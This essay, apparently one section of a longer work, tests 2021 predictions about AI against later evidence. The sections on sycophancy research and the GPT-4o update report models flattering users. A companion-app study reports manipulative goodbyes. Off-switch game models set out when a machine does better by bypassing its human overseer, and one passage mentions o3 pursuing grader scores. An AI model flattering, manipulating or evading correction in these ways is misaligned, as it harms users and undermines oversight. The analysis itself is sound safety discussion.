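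In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to flattery. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

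Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the flattering model felt 25% more strongly that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, people thought less of advice when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

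The person most likely to suffer is the friend or sister still waiting for the user's apology. She never used the product, so she can't rate it or cancel a subscription. Users' choices among products can't correct a harm that falls on someone else.

The experiments are weaker evidence about Fridman's business case. The comparison model's replies were critical of the participant's conduct, so the experiments don't show how flattery compares with a neutral reply. Participants also gave their opinions straight after the conversation, whereas Fridman was talking about how people feel at the end of the week. A company could survive a 13% disadvantage on first impressions if honest products kept their users for longer, but the researchers didn't follow users for long enough to find out.

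Some companion apps make it harder to leave than Fridman wanted. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), GPT-4o played users who chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers found six kinds of manipulative tactics in some of the replies, including implying that the companion would suffer if the user left and pressing the user with more questions. The user can still close the app, but such replies make doing so feel unkind. It is unclear how much lasting harm this does. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such products, treats the dangers inferred from companies' incentives as hypotheses that still need testing.

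### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran something like these experiments on the public when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Among other changes, it added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as an extra reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also endorsed delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

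Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

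This is good evidence for Fridman's claim that contact with the public exposes failures. Within days, the release revealed a fault that testing had missed, and OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block future launches. But user approval had helped cause the fault, and OpenAI had then given that approval more weight than the concerns of testers who sensed the problem. The company also had a written standard that discourages sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Fridman had recommended this, but OpenAI had to choose it deliberately.

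The fault was also easy to spot, since people soon make fun of a chatbot that gushes over everything. The milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured is harder to catch, because people who mistake agreement for fairness see no reason to complain.

Approval can even make a model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company kept the old model available to paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users objected again. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". The protests don't show that the model was harming anyone, because OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update long before and some customers had only wanted more time to move their creative work. But people could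 become just as attached to a harmful model.

Regulators could act against sycophancy where customers don't, but in March 2026 Cheng and colleagues called it a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm". They suggested that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

A system can therefore succeed with people without caring about them, as long as it keeps their approval. Customer choice probably does improve products when mistakes are obvious and harm the person who chose the product. Often neither condition holds for personal advice and companionship, the uses in which Fridman most hoped machines would be good for people. For these uses, developers have to reward something other than approval and notice when that isn't working while they can still switch back to the old version.

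## Will gradual progress and human supervision last?

OpenAI was able to undo its sycophantic update because it saw the problem within days and still had the older model. Fridman expected AI to progress gradually over decades and humans to supervise it as it did. These two forecasts support each other. Slower progress gives supervisors more chances to find and fix a fault before the next system arrives.

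### How fast AI has improved

Harris cited AlphaZero as evidence that AI can advance quickly, saying it needed only about four hours to become the best chess player in the world. But that figure covers a single training run, not the years its maker, DeepMind, had spent on earlier programs. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner.

A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, is less like chess. It puts a system into an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. These are the scores since then:

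| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading systems | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio reported the first perfect score in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), and Mowshowitz quoted the standard score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

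In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this made a big difference for an earlier model. Only the scores in the standard column are directly comparable, and the best of them rose from almost nothing to 70% in eight months. That is far longer than AlphaZero's four hours, but far shorter than decades.

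Fridman said that human intelligence is "not just about chess", and he still has a point. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the earlier model impressive but expected plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks. So machines may well lack much of what people take for granted. This is not very reassuring, because a machine that is brilliant at science but bad at telling what people want is more dangerous than one that is mediocre at both.

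The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects the remaining progress to be fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By "overtake" they mean that a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the best researchers in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is roughly superintelligence. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

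AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly moved their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even under their most aggressive model, the acceleration that they inferred from METR's estimate in November had less than a 4% chance.

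The forecast moved this far mostly because of one estimate about one company, so it could move back. But two decades from the 2021 conversation is 2041, so even if the group is wrong by ten years, the change would still come faster than Fridman expected.

He was right that AI would spread through society. More than a billion people now use it, about four years after the release of ChatGPT. He seems to have thought that passing through the "funnel of society" would slow AI down, but it did little to slow it because most people already owned a device that could reach a chatbot.

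### Self-driving cars

Harris called self-driving cars a good test case. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and he imagined that machines might reduce this to 400.

Fridman had worked on the problem himself in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018), which set out seven principles for what he called shared autonomy, beginning with "Keep the human driver in the loop." He argued that because driving is very hard and people are great at it, engineers should perfect the cooperation between driver and car and accept that the car will drive imperfectly. The car would track the driver's gaze, learn from the driver's habits, and communicate its limitations openly. He built a prototype on these principles, which are close to the integration argument applied to a single car.

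Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, removed the driver instead. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same areas at the same times. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 90% fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury. The study passed peer review, but Waymo conducted it.

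*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller advantage on a different measure. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison (Awan, *Waymo research*, 2026), so it is too early to judge Harris's figure of 400.

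Fridman said machines would have to convince people that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have gone a long way towards doing that, but without the driver he wanted to keep in the loop. Keeping the driver has its own dangers. IIHS warns that watching a partly automated car is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A driver who has watched the car drive perfectly for a year probably supervises it less well than she did on the first day.

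People still supervise Waymo, but less directly. US regulators collect crash reports, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage so that others can calculate a crash rate. Other companies don't, and IIHS says this makes it impossible to know how common crashes are for their vehicles. Even so, cars are an easy case for this kind of supervision, because a crash is obvious and happens in one place, and a fleet of bad cars can be taken off the road.

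### Maven and the Minab school

Fridman's example was military AI working beside the people who make strategic decisions. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, has now worked beside such people in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

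The cause is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

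Suppose a human did make the decision on each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams shared the work equally, each would have about 14 minutes per target, which is enough to read a file but perhaps not to discover that it is out of date. Officers may have checked many targets weeks earlier, so the actual time spent on each could be much longer.

Armies also make such mistakes without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. So Minab is poor evidence that AI chose badly. It is better evidence that having a human present is not enough, because that person can protect people only with the time and information to say no. An army that buys a targeting system for its speed has a reason to cut that time.

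### Good but reckless people

Harris worried about smart, otherwise good people who will "flip a switch" without knowing what comes next. He mentioned the first nuclear test, before which some physicists were still checking their calculations, and later tests whose power they had badly misjudged. His more useful example was James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix*. Watson knew what he was looking for, and Harris was struck by how much of his attention went to finding the structure of DNA before his rival Linus Pauling did.

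Anthropic is a good test of this worry, since it was founded by people who thought AI was dangerous. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to do so. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited this decision when it organised a statement in November. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

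A serious argument for dropping the promise is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones may take the lead. But every company can make this argument about its rivals and believe it. Perhaps none of the people involved are reckless, then, but the outcome is much the same as if they were.

This is only one company's decision, and others may have added safeguards in the meantime. But Fridman expected safety switches to accumulate as AI developed, and this company removed one in the same year that, by METR's estimate, AI progress had reached twice its earlier speed.

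### When a machine would accept correction

So far the supervisors have been the weak point. Harris also wanted the machines to stay "perpetually amenable" to correction, and a simple model describes when they would.

Harris had sketched a plan of Stuart Russell's, which Russell, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In the paper, a machine has the same goals as a human but is unsure whether a certain act would be good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

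If the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A human who is always right would allow the good act and block the bad one, so waiting for her decision yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine therefore does best by letting her control the off switch, even if nobody forces it to.

Now suppose that she gets it wrong with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting then yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. When *e* is above 0.4, this is less than 2, and the machine does better by ignoring her.

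The 0.4 equals the chance that the act is bad because, with these payoffs, waiting is worthwhile only as long as the human is wrong less often than the machine would be if it went ahead. A machine that is 99% sure should therefore wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that supervision will last. As machines get better at judging what is good for people, people have to meet a higher standard, and they are not improving as fast.

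If the machine's confidence is justified, overruling her is good for her, at least on average. The danger is that a machine that is confident but wrong would ignore her for the same reason. The model also assumes that the machine shares her goals. A machine whose goal is a high score from its grader, as OpenAI's o3's increasingly seemed to be in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, has no such reason to wait for her.

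Human supervision can fail even when nobody makes mistakes, because the human and the machine may each know things the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues (2024) modeled this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a machine with exactly the human's goals, helping a perfectly rational human, will sometimes do best by avoiding the off switch.

A hypothetical hospital machine dispenses two drugs that look identical to the doctor. One is safe for everybody, and the other is very dangerous in pregnancy. The machine can tell the drugs apart, but only the doctor knows who is pregnant. If the machine asks for her approval every time, she has to refuse both drugs to pregnant patients, even the one that would have helped them. The machine does better if it dispenses the safe drug without asking and waits for her approval only when it has the dangerous one.

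If the machine could tell the doctor everything it knew, including which drug it has, it would have no reason to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can make a machine defer less. A superintelligence's communication would always be limited, because it would know far more than it could explain to anyone in the time available.

### Living with something stronger

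Fridman thought AI would be aligned "in the way we humans are aligned with each other". People are aligned partly because they can hurt and help one another. Harris compared people living with a superintelligence to birds, which can do very little to hurt or help people.

David Hume considered almost this case in 1751, in section III of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and that the creatures could have no property or rights. He wrote that dealings with them could not be called society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

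If Hume is right, the alignment Fridman described would weaken as the gap in power grew, and people would come to depend on the machines being humane in the ordinary sense. That is not necessarily hopeless, since people do protect birds and sometimes make real sacrifices to do so. Yet *Decline of the North American avifauna* (Rosenberg et al., 2019) found that North America has nearly three billion fewer birds than in 1970, and hardly anybody wanted that to happen.

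Hume also warned about who decides that the gap is large enough. He said Europeans had imagined themselves that far above the native people of America, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein reply, in effect, that law can make cooperation worthwhile between parties who don't care about each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they start from an AI whose goals conflict with people's. People can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, and it can't trust any promise they make, so each side does best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein would give such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade, and an attacker would lose the gains from future trade.

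Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the machine, once, and peaceful trade is worth 10 a year. A machine that plans more than ten years ahead will keep the peace. If people become less useful and trade with them is worth only 1 a year, the machine has to plan more than a century ahead to keep the peace.

Economists would rightly point out that someone who is better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others, but that gain can be smaller than the cost of keeping the others alive. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped feeding most of them. The proposal therefore seems strongest while machines and people are roughly equal in ability. It is also in tension with Harris's demand, because an AI with property and a lawyer is harder to correct.

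People could lose control even if machines never attack anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, those institutions can run without most people and have less reason to serve them. People could try to protect their place in the economy through politics, but they would be losing political influence too.

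This is the most direct challenge to the integration argument because it accepts Fridman's prediction that people will work beside AI, become convinced that it does the job better, and give it more responsibility. Each step can be sensible, and every machine can do what its owner wants. Fridman thought AI would fit into human society because it would need people, but the need for people may shrink as integration continues.

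Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often treat them worse. The comparison leaves some room for hope, because Norway has prospered on oil and remained a democracy. But it had been a democracy for decades before anyone found oil in its waters.
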